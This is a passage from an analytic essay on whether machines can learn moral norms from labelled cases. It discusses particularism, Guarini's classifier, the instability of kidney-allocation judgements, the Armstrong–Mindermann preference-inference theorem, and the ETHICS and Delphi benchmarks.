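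For machine learning, the main question is therefore whether the list of exceptions is short enough to record. Dancy maintains that even if reasons happened to follow exact principles, holism would make those principles "cosmic accidents". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, for instance, then pleasure counts towards goodness only when malice is absent, and that pattern is not accidental.

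Both sides usually accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral fact. Patients A and B meet this condition, because only one of them has received a threat. A complete description of a case would therefore be enough to settle its verdict. This doesn't help a developer much, because a rule connecting complete descriptions to verdicts could be an enormous list full of irrelevant detail. No new patient would match an old one in every respect, so the program would also need a way to identify which differences to ignore.

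### Is there a pattern to learn?

The philosopher John McDowell raised a more radical doubt, that moral concepts may be "shapeless" in non-moral terms. For example, an insult, a silence and an expensive present might all be cruel. Somebody who did not understand why they are cruel might find nothing that they share, and so be unable to recognise another cruel act.

Promises present a similar difficulty. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, considers the principle that people should keep their promises, except those they ought not to have made. To remove the word "ought", somebody would have to say in morally neutral terms which promises are permissible. Habib may promise to take Jasmine to a parade because he is her father, while a stranger may not make the same promise without consulting her parents. Whether a promise is permissible also depends on which promises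 the person has already permissibly made. A list of inputs for promises would have to cover family, professional and other social relations, and the rights and obligations that come with them.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out that people learn words like "right" and "cruel" from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases, mostly in agreement with one another. They argue that nobody could learn to do this from examples that had nothing in common, so a pattern must connect the cases, even if nobody can state it.

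This argument is strong against the claim that moral verdicts have no pattern at all, but weaker against the claim that they have no pattern in a given set of inputs. Children learn about cruelty by seeing faces, hearing tones of voice and comparing feelings of their own, rather than from a row of scores. A pattern that a child can find may therefore be missing from a hospital's database.

Dancy answered that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A network has a training procedure, but nobody gives it a principle such as "killing is wrong". *Rules*, a paper on moral knowledge and the brain, also draws on neural networks to explain such knowledge as a skill. However, a trained network is itself a fixed formula that turns inputs into verdicts. If it judged new cases correctly, that formula would be the kind of pattern Jackson, Pettit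 and Smith argued for, and Dancy would be right only in saying that people need not be able to express it as a principle.

Two other generalists, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, argue that even wise people could not judge new situations reliably unless a finite number of considerations mattered, with a finite number of conditions that switch them on and off. Some particularists respond that moral wisdom is a skill that works in a wide range of situations but can fail in utterly novel ones. If so, a program trained on wise people's verdicts would have no reliable labels for those cases, where it would need them most.

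### Jack, Jill and the violinist

In a later paper, the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion about neural networks. His Moral Case Classifier classifies short descriptions in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case also mentions motives and consequences, drawn from six motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. The network receives a case one phrase at a time and copies the values of its 24 hidden units into a working memory before the next phrase. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

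Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training worked far better when the network received verdicts on the partial descriptions as well as the complete ones. Some networks could not learn the cases without these additional verdicts.

Some of the cases follow an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys for nine months. Guarini labelled it permissible to allow someone to die to escape an imposed burden like this one, but impermissible to kill for the same purpose. The training set contained four cases of each kind. In the test set, the trained model classified all 33 cases of killing as impermissible and all 33 cases of allowing someone to die as permissible.

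The network generalised from a handful of labels, and cases with the same consequence got opposite verdicts depending on the act. Dancy might welcome this, but Guarini also examined how the network reached its outputs. When the input included only the fact that one person killed the other, the output was "impermissible". When he replaced the act with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the output was "permissible". He concluded that, in the network, killing counts against an act, escaping a burden counts in its favour, and killing outweighs escape when both are present.

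He also compared the hidden units' values across cases. One case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, using a distance measure that accounts for how widely each group is spread, even though the network classified it as impermissible. This suggests that the killing and the escape have separate, opposite effects on where the case falls, rather than counting only as an indivisible whole.

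Thomson used the violinist case to persuade people to reconsider abortion after rape, and some readers changed their verdict because the two cases seemed alike. The network's hidden units reflected this kind of similarity, but the network could not use it to revise a verdict because it only classifies cases. Guarini suggests that a separate process would have to extract the standards implicit in the hidden units and reason about them.

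Guarini takes a position between Dancy and the strict generalists. He thinks some features always count in the same direction, subject to a manageable list of conditions, but how much they count depends on the context. Planning a killing in advance makes it worse if the killer is a bank robber, but in a just war of self-defence, careful planning may make killing less bad because it limits the violence.

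Guarini's results count against the extreme view that features make no separate contribution. They are weaker evidence against Dancy, who can accept that features contribute separately and deny only that each one always counts in the same direction. The verdicts on partial descriptions may also have led the network to treat each phrase separately. Guarini supplied the labels and the phrases, so the network could find only the kind of pattern his cases contained. It had no input, for example, for whether Jill was Jack's daughter.

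### Who does the moral work?

Many of Guarini's phrases already contain moral judgements, such as that people are "innocent" or a burden is "imposed". In the extreme case, the input would be the verdict. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that if "murder" means "wrongful killing", then "murder is always wrong" is true but trivial. Similarly, a program that learned to label every "wrongful killing" as wrong would have learned nothing about killing.

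Scores such as "harm = 2" fall somewhere in between, because the program still has to weigh the harm against other duties. But a one-point difference in a score can decide the case. MedEthEx advises trying again to persuade the chemotherapy patient who denies that he has cancer, yet it would accept his refusal if an ethicist had scored it as fully autonomous. The dispute is mostly over whether his denial undermines his autonomy, and a person settles that question before the program receives any data.

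This division of labour explains how MedEthEx could learn a usable rule from four cases. People reduce thousands of possible facts about a patient to scores on three duties. Because they have already recognised the moral concepts in each case, the program doesn't need to find a pattern in the non-moral facts that matches those concepts. Guarini notes that the resulting principle is short enough for a person to reason with, but covers a very limited domain.

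This is fine if the aim is to help an ethicist weigh duties consistently. But the program's accuracy is no evidence that it could recognise harm or autonomy in a medical record without a person to score them.

### Finding what matters in a story

Language models can read a whole story, so nobody has to choose a list of inputs, but test stories usually contain clues about what matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe how writers include the morally important details, leave out the weather and the furniture, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with an explicit dilemma. Readers expect the remaining details to be relevant, so the writer has done much of the sorting for them. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that almost all used such prepared cases. By their count, only one gave models a raw stream of information.

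Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this preparation matters. In both, six language models read 12 short stories and were asked to identify the morally relevant features of each, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers selected the best human answer for each story. Other people then compared pairs of answers and judged which had done each task better, rather than choosing between verdicts as such.

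The first experiment used stories from published collections and had 590 judges. For the second, the researchers started with unpublished third-person narratives, had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded language, and had a moral philosopher choose the final 12. These stories mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. This experiment had 586 judges, and professional philosophers also answered.

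The study reports its results as log-odds. The table converts them into the estimated chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the public's on identifying relevant features.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
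| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than the public on any task with the published stories. With the new stories, three did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing them. The models did as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions. This fits the idea that they could reason about relevant features but had more trouble finding them.

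The experiments do not isolate the cause, though. The stories, the judges and the people who wrote the human answers all differed between the two experiments, and most of the judges lived in North America in the first and in Britain in the second. Every result is relative to the human answers, so unusually good ones would also have made the models look worse. The published stories may also have been in the models' training data. A much better test would give the same judges two versions of each story, one tidy and one cluttered. Oddly, the philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Perhaps moral philosophy does not improve these skills, or perhaps the judges could not recognise the improvement.

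The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Later models are far more capable, so its percentages are a poor guide to what current models would miss. The study's distinction still applies to them, since a good verdict on a prepared story does not show that a model would have picked out the same facts from a patient's full record.

One result suggests that models could help find omitted inputs. On the published stories, four of the six models were significantly better than the public at identifying further information that might matter, and Gemini kept an advantage on the new stories. If a model identified possible pressure on patient B as something to check, the hospital could obtain the fact that its three inputs left out. According to Snoswell and colleagues, only three of the 69 papers tested whether models can detect when more information is needed.

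### Learning from similarity

A developer could also avoid listing inputs by telling a program how similar the cases are to one another. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether a program learns people's values better when it groups actions the way people do.

The researchers wrote 50 short actions based on the justice part of the ETHICS dataset, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Groups of 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100 on each of ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and compassion. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs. The learning program was given a table of similarities instead of the text, and used it to estimate an action's score from the scores of similar ones.

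A simplified calculation shows why the table matters. Suppose the program is given scores of 10 for stealing the quarter and 70 for buying a coffee, and must estimate one for refusing to pay a taxi driver. If the table gives the refusal a similarity of 0.9 to stealing and 0.1 to buying coffee, the weighted average is 16. A table based on wording might reverse these similarities, because buying coffee and refusing to pay the driver both involve payment, and the estimate would then be 64.

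Wynn and colleagues took similarity tables from 20 language and text-embedding models and measured how closely each matched the human table. The program learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 choices, receiving a score after each, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Tables closer to the human one generally led to better choices among these unseen actions, with correlations of 0.63 for morality, 0.53 for compassion and 0.35 for fairness. There was no significant benefit for judging how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it.

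The human table worked very well for morality. With it, the program chose an unseen action rated below 50 about 18 times in 1,000, compared with about 438 times with a table based only on the length of each description. The human table was much less useful for compassion, where the program still made about 410 such choices in 1,000.

These results are good evidence that a learner's starting point affects how far it can generalise from a few labels, but they do not show that similarity removes the need for moral inputs. When people judge that refusing to pay a taxi driver is like stealing, they may be responding to the wrong in both acts. The table would then contain part of the answer, much as an ethicist's scores do.

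One action on Wynn and colleagues' list is to stop bringing wine to a friend's board game nights because he has admitted that he is a recovering alcoholic. Bringing wine is normally generous, but the friend's admission is a reason to stop. The wording resembles that of another action on the list, to stop driving a friend to work after he gets fired. A program that knows the actions only through a table can distinguish them if the people or models that made the table understood why the wine matters. If the description had left out the friend's alcoholism, no table based on it could have helped.

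## Do people's judgements make reliable labels?

A case description can include every relevant fact and still have a bad label, because the person who judged it may have been undecided, careless or wrong. Choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney are useful for measuring how reliable labels are, because the inputs are few and explicit. If a person's answer changes when the same case is repeated, the recorded facts cannot be the reason.

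### The same patients, ten times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which members of the public judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the repetition harder to notice. The first study described patients by years of life gained, child dependents, alcoholic drinks per day and past serious crimes. The second used years gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity, and showed each repeated pair twice a session. The results cover participants who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

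Participants gave their usual answer to the easy repeated pairs about 99 percent of the time. In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. Participants chose A 52.9 percent of the time.

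On the four pairs that divided people most, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86 to 90 percent of the time on average. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the measure can't fall below 50 percent and someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would average about 59 percent. For the pair above, given the average and spread of the scores, two answers picked at random from the same participant would conflict about one time in five.

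Accidental choices explain little of this instability, since participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. Haste does not seem to be the cause either, because on the hard pairs people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact and used these weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, answers tended to be less stable when a participant's scores for the two patients were closer.

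The most informative cases for learning a norm are likely to have the least reliable labels, because the pairs that are hard to judge are usually the ones that separate one candidate norm from another.

Asking the same question more than once can make labels more reliable. If a person has a settled view and departs from it at random 14 percent of the time, the majority of three answers will match that view about 95 percent of the time. But some participants may have no settled view. A person who considers two patients equally deserving could choose either one without changing their mind, and asking again would not reveal a preference.

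Developers can also try to reduce the number of labels they need through active learning, in which a program chooses each new question by how informative the answer is likely to be. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested this on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024). One version learned faster than random questioning when answers were only slightly noisy. When the simulated people changed their values drastically and the cases had many inputs, active learning did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because it relied on outdated answers. It also lost its advantage when the person's real rule was very different from any the program could represent.

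### Did the rule change, or only the answers?

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a benchmark, they did the same with answers generated by applying a fixed rule without error. The table gives the average agreement between random forests, which combine many decision trees.

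| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The researchers take the gap between the first and last rows as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The gap could also arise without such a change, because a person with constant weights who wavers on close calls would produce less consistent models than a rule that never wavers.

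People also appear to agree with themselves only about six points more than with strangers, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. However, each model in the first row learned from a single session, while each model in the second row learned from all of one person's sessions. Smaller samples make models less consistent, so people probably agree with themselves more than this comparison suggests.

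### How people reach a verdict

Keswani and colleagues' interviews with twenty members of the public help to explain why people's judgements waver. Participants often began by discarding facts. Several ignored small differences, and some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because they felt that losing a parent is terrible whether one child is left or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

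To resolve hard choices, some people gave each patient points, while others relied on a single fact. Comparing the same two patients, one participant went by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list, and they chose different patients. Even people who agreed that a fact mattered could disagree about why. Some saw heavy drinking as a sign that a patient might not look after the new kidney, while others saw it as past misconduct that should lower the patient's priority.

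While explaining their reasons, four of the twenty participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant. One first said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Some participants wanted more information and said it might change their decision. People may make different assumptions about missing information on different days, so leaving something out of a description can also make the labels unstable.

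Many studies model such judgements as a weighted sum, which cannot represent some of these habits. Suppose a person treats dependents as a yes-or-no matter and makes two choices:

- The person prefers a patient with one dependent and 15 years to gain over a patient with two dependents and 10 years to gain.
- The person prefers a patient with one dependent and 10 years to gain over a patient with no dependents and 25 years to gain.

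Let *d* be the weight on each dependent and *y* the weight on each year, with *y* above zero. The first choice requires *d* to be less than 5*y*, and the second requires it to be more than 15*y*. No weights satisfy both, although the person's rule is simple and consistent.

If-then rules can express cut-offs, but Keswani and colleagues point out that covering every situation might take too many rules to be practical, and each person would need a different set. Neural networks can fit complicated patterns but are hard to inspect. The interviews have limits too, because people may describe their own reasoning inaccurately and each participant judged only three pairs.

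### A model built from people's own rules

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that works in two stages, as many of the interviewed participants seemed to. The model first converts each fact about a patient into a score, using a curve learned from the person's answers. The curve can be a straight line, a step or flat, and its shape can depend on another fact. It then adds up each patient's scores and converts the difference between the totals into a probability of choosing the first patient.

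The researchers trained the model on 70 percent of each person's answers from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies and tested it on the rest. They also created five artificial decision-makers with known rules based on the interviews. The table gives average accuracy on the test answers for the better of the model's two versions.

| Model | First study, four facts | Second study, five facts | Artificial decision-makers |
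|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than a weighted sum, but the two can describe the same person very differently. In both models of one participant in the first study, dependents and drinking mattered most. Only the two-stage model showed that having any dependents mattered much more than how many there were, and that years gained counted only for patients with no dependents. It correctly predicted 78 percent of this person's answers, compared with 76 percent for the weighted sum.

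These scores alone give a developer little reason to prefer either description. The artificial decision-makers provide better evidence because their rules are known. One awarded a point each for the larger gain in life, having dependents and waiting more than six years, with random noise added to the difference in points. The two-stage model recovered the steps for dependents and waiting time, while the weighted sum obscured them. But Cousins and colleagues chose rules of the kind their model was built to represent, so this test can't show that real people follow such rules.

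### Language models as judges of the same patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested language models from 2024 and early 2025 on choices like these. The models generally agreed with the majority of people when the facts clearly favoured one patient, but often differed when some facts favoured each patient. People tended to prioritise a patient's age over drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. Current models may have different priorities.

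Human answers also varied more than the models' answers. Across 14 pairs, about 17 percent of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of each model's repeated answers. The paper treats this as a failure to reflect reasonable disagreement. That is a fair criticism of a system meant to represent a population, but a single person asked the same easy question repeatedly would also give nearly the same answer each time. The results on indecision are stronger evidence. When the choices included flipping a coin, people chose it much more often than the models did, and rewording that option made little difference.

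The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each person. Qwen-3-14B did best, improving from 58 to 77 percent accuracy. A decision tree trained on the same answers scored 78 percent, so the language model's wider knowledge gave it no advantage here. Both may have been close to the highest accuracy possible for a model that doesn't know who is answering.

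After fine-tuning on data that included coin flips, the models chose the coin much more often, but they did not learn when people are undecided. More than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed over 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

### A planner and a reward

Even perfectly stable answers would not be enough to identify a person's values, according to a theorem in Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. It concerns a learner that observes behaviour and tries to infer what the person wants. The theorem uses three terms:

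- The policy is what the person does in every possible situation.
- The reward is a number for each action in each situation, representing how much the person values it.
- The planner is whatever turns the reward into the policy, including the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes.

The learner has to infer both the planner and the reward from the policy alone. This is like having to name two numbers when given only their product, 12. If a person gives the kidney to patient A, at least three explanations fit that choice.

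| Explanation | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes A whatever the values are |

The same construction works for every choice the person could make. The last row also shows that any reward can fit, because a planner that ignores the reward produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. More observation does not help, since the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. The hospital program could have distinguished its benefit rule from its consent rule by seeing a patient who refused a large benefit, but no case can separate the explanations here. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, data cannot change the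 relative probability of explanations that make identical predictions.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take the shortest program that describes any planner and reward fitting the behaviour.
2. A short extra instruction, "run the planner on the reward", gives the policy.
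3. A few more instructions turn the policy into one of the strange explanations. For the indifferent person, they are "set every value to zero and follow this policy". For the rational one, they are "give each action the person takes a value of 1 and every other action 0".
4. The strange explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

A learner also cannot use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. If the sign of every value is reversed, and the planner reverses them back before using them, the behaviour stays the same and the program becomes only slightly longer. A learner that relied on simplicity could therefore conclude that a person hates everything they appear to want.

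The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these extra instructions are short. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest program, just as a speaker who grew up with "grue" would find "green" the complicated word. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the strange ones, because it must include the size of every human bias. The proof shows only that the sensible explanation is at most slightly simpler than the strange ones.

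Their poker example is more realistic. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same call. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would normally reveal her motive, but only to an observer who already assumes that people usually pursue what they want.

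### What this means for labels

Giving a label, by clicking a button or writing a word, is also behaviour. A learner that takes the label "treat" at face value assumes that the person was trying to give the right verdict and succeeded. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that labelled data supply the kind of assumption the theorem requires. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what people value and what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't establish.

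Hardly anyone would object to assuming that labellers are sincere, and this assumption rules out the anti-rational labeller. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues made a similar assumption when they had their simulated agents choose better options more often than worse ones. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent learning as people normally practise it, because everyone starts with some assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair". They note that people constantly judge what others want and where others are irrational, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and a machine given a few of them might be able to infer the rest from data. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and that moral values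 matter more than tastes. They doubt that anyone could write out the full list by hand.

The harder problem is separating values from biases when either could plausibly explain a judgement. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried that being parents made them favour patients with dependents. Their answers would be the same whether this preference was a bias or a moral insight gained from raising children. Repeating the question would not distinguish the two, because a consistent bias produces consistent labels. Labellers' liking for long or flattering answers poses the same problem. Someone has to decide, partly on moral grounds, which influences on a judgement count as errors.

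### What people judge and what is right

Even if a program corrected every slip and bias the labellers would disown, it would learn only what they think is right, which may differ from what is right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) criticise learning ethics from data for this reason in *Taking Principles Seriously*. They argue that the fact that many people find deception unethical does not show that it is unethical. A developer could add the premise that machines ought to share people's values, but would then have to justify it. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist remarks.

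Hiring ethicists to do the labelling does not make the labels reliable. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson cite research in which professional ethicists' judgements of cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. They add that a program can't learn the principles for judging whether its training data are sound from those same data, because this would be circular. They propose taking principles from ethical theory and using machine learning only to establish facts. For example, a principle might forbid treating competent patients against their will, and a trained program could estimate whether a particular patient is competent.

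Defenders of learning from cases can reply that the only evidence in ethics is considered judgements, which are those that people make carefully and still accept on reflection. Philosophers also test principles against these judgements. If a principle implied that slavery was acceptable, most would reject the principle. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the process of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. On this view, a label is evidence about what is right, as an observation is evidence in science, and one bad label does not discredit the rest.

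Kim, Hooker and Donaldson would not accept that judgements are the only evidence, because they think obligations can be derived from first principles without relying on conflicting intuitions. But they do not defend their principles in detail, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident in a principle without considering what it implies in particular cases. Treating judgements as evidence also respects the gap between "is" and "ought", because it adds the moral premise that careful judgements tend to be right. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of the same gap, and the remedy is similar.

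The reply is convincing for considered judgements, but few datasets contain them. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study typically spent six or seven seconds on a hard pair. The interviews showed that some people change their minds once they have to give reasons. Labels collected through discussion would be better evidence, but much more expensive. Armstrong and Mindermann add that reflective equilibrium is underdefined and disputed, so people could follow it carefully and still reach different norms.

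### When labellers disagree

Developers often combine many people's answers by majority vote. This removes some random error, but it can also erase a minority's considered view. It can even produce labels that fit no ranking of the patients. This can happen when one labeller considers only waiting time, another only years of life gained and a third only the number of dependents.

| Patient | Years waiting | Years gained | Dependents |
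|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 10 | 2 |

X beats Y by two votes to one, because X has waited longer and has more dependents. Y beats Z on waiting time and years gained, and Z beats X on years gained and dependents. Each labeller is consistent, but the majority labels form a cycle. A program that scores each patient separately must get at least one of the three labels wrong, and collecting more answers from the same people would not change this.

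Gabriel responds to disagreement by arguing that developers should look for principles that people with different reasonable beliefs could accept, rather than for the true moral theory. DeepMind (2020) sees particular promise in voting and broad public deliberation, which treat people as equals and could give the principles wide legitimacy. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to reach agreement. In such an assembly, the three labellers might agree on how much waiting time, years gained and dependents should each count, and then rank X, Y and Z without creating a cycle.

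## Do models trained on written moral cases learn norms or wording?

A case written as ordinary text doesn't come with scores for the interests involved. In one example from the ETHICS dataset, Eric sees a man running for the lift and presses the button to close the doors. The text doesn't mention that the man wants to catch the lift, or that holding the doors would delay Eric by only a few seconds. A language model has to infer both facts, and it can do so because of pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing before being trained on labelled cases.

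Pretraining makes some norms much more likely than others before training on cases begins, so a model can learn from fewer labels. But the pretraining text includes many published dilemmas and discussions of them, so a model may give the right answer because it has seen a similar case. Written cases also offer many more possible shortcuts than cases described by a short list of scores, because a name, a synonym or the order of two options can change while every fact that matters stays the same.

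### A test made of clear-cut cases

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, created ETHICS to measure how well language models predict widely shared moral judgements. Each of its five parts asks a different question:

- **Justice:** is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or for claiming that someone deserves something?
- **Virtue:** does a character trait, such as honesty, fit what the person did?
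- **Deontology, or duties:** does this excuse override a request, and does this duty follow from a person's role?
- **Utilitarianism:** which of two events is more pleasant for the person involved?
- **Commonsense morality:** did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

Crowdworkers wrote many of the cases in sets. The cases in a set differ by only a few words but have different labels. In the other version of Eric's case, he holds the door open with his foot. These sets work as separating cases because a model that relies on the words the cases share will give the same answer to every case in the set. For justice, virtue and duties, Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit only when a model got every case in a set right.

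They also built a "Hard Test" from the cases that two small language models got most badly wrong. They trained the models on four fifths of all the cases, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. The idea was that if a small model can solve a case, the wording may be giving the answer away.

The table shows the percentage correct on the normal test, followed by the percentage on the Hard Test.

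| Model | Justice | Commonsense | Average of all five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 6.3 / 6.3 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 24.2 / 24.2 |
| Word averaging | 10.3 / 6.6 | 62.9 / 44.0 | 33.5 / 22.2 |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 15.2 / 11.9 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 39.3 / 32.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 56.7 / 38.0 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 68.0 / 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 59.9 / 38.2 | 85.1 / 59.0 | 71.0 / 47.9 |

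The word-averaging program ignores word order. On commonsense cases, it beat guessing on the normal test but did worse than guessing on the Hard Test. Vocabulary alone therefore predicts the label fairly often, and the filter selected cases in which it predicts the wrong one. RoBERTa-large lost 27 points on the same cases, which suggests that it also relied partly on vocabulary.

GPT-3 lost only 7 points, possibly because it had seen at most 32 labelled examples and so had little chance to learn the dataset's quirks. The filtering may also have favoured GPT-3, because the two models used as filters were small relatives of BERT and RoBERTa, and the fine-tuned models probably shared their weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the normal test an extra round of checking, which may have left more wrong labels in the Hard Test. The drop in scores therefore probably overstates how much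 the models depended on wording.

Even in 2020, the best models used much more than vocabulary. ALBERT-xxlarge got every item right in 59.9 percent of the justice sets. Each set has four items, so a model whose errors were independent would need to judge 88 percent of items correctly to get that score.

Some of the errors came from the wording of the cases. In one case, a narrator advised a woman to get sterilised "to improve the gene pool". BERT-base, an earlier model, gave a 55 percent probability that this was clearly wrong when the woman was named Lauren and 46 percent when she was named Ruth. Changing "advised her" to "commanded her" raised the probability from 37 to 63 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues treat both changes as evidence of sensitivity to framing, but a command is arguably worse than advice, so the change of name is better evidence. RoBERTa-large, trained to rate how pleasant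 events are, scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident.

ETHICS excludes, by design, moral dilemmas and cases on which crowdworkers disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many cases in which serious interests conflict.

### Delphi and its critics

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi by training a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has about thirteen times as many labelled judgements as ETHICS, one of its sources. The model had 11 billion parameters and had already received extra training in answering commonsense questions. Delphi scored 92.8 percent on held-out judgements, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, which had no training on the Norm Bank.

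Jiang and colleagues took the gap as evidence that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But the held-out judgements came from the same sources as the training data, so Delphi had also learned the collection's phrasing and its crowdworkers' habits. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap came from this familiarity and how much from a better grasp of morality.

Delphi's answers to slightly altered phrases are more informative. It distinguished between different reasons for killing a bear, and it called throwing a metal ball "dangerous" but throwing a meatball "rude". It had apparently learned something about how these objects affect people. However, its developers chose these examples, and they also acknowledged that Delphi was inconsistent and had pervasive biases.

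*A Word on Machine Ethics* argues that the training data mix moral judgements with other kinds of judgement. Delphi responded "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Whether someone "should" do their homework may depend on their desires, goals or the rules. It is hard for a model to infer which norm produced a label when the same label can express medical advice, etiquette or a moral duty.

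The same critics also object, more broadly, that a model of this kind can at best mimic the population that supplied its labels. Much of Delphi's text came from Reddit, and the crowdworkers were mostly white and American. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that Fraser and colleagues found Delphi's outputs matched liberal Western views, such as giving autonomy priority over community and divinity. The critics add that ethics develops through argument and dissent, which an average of present opinion leaves out. They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes people's views, arguing that a program that tells a user "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement.

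In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues argue that AI systems already screen job applicants and drive cars, so machines make decisions with moral consequences whether or not anyone teaches them morality. The paper also presents Delphi as only part of what is needed, since Rawls's reflective equilibrium lets principles of justice overrule a widely held belief. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that popular opinion isn't ethics.

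Both sets of scores are now out of date, and comparable figures for the latest models are hard to find. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) write that ordinary pretraining, training to follow instructions and feedback from human raters have largely solved at least some kinds of moral reasoning. If so, models did not need a dedicated dataset of moral judgements like Delphi's, although the raters' feedback includes moral judgements too. Most current debate is about how models reach acceptable answers and whether they will keep giving them in unfamiliar cases.

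### The facsimile problem

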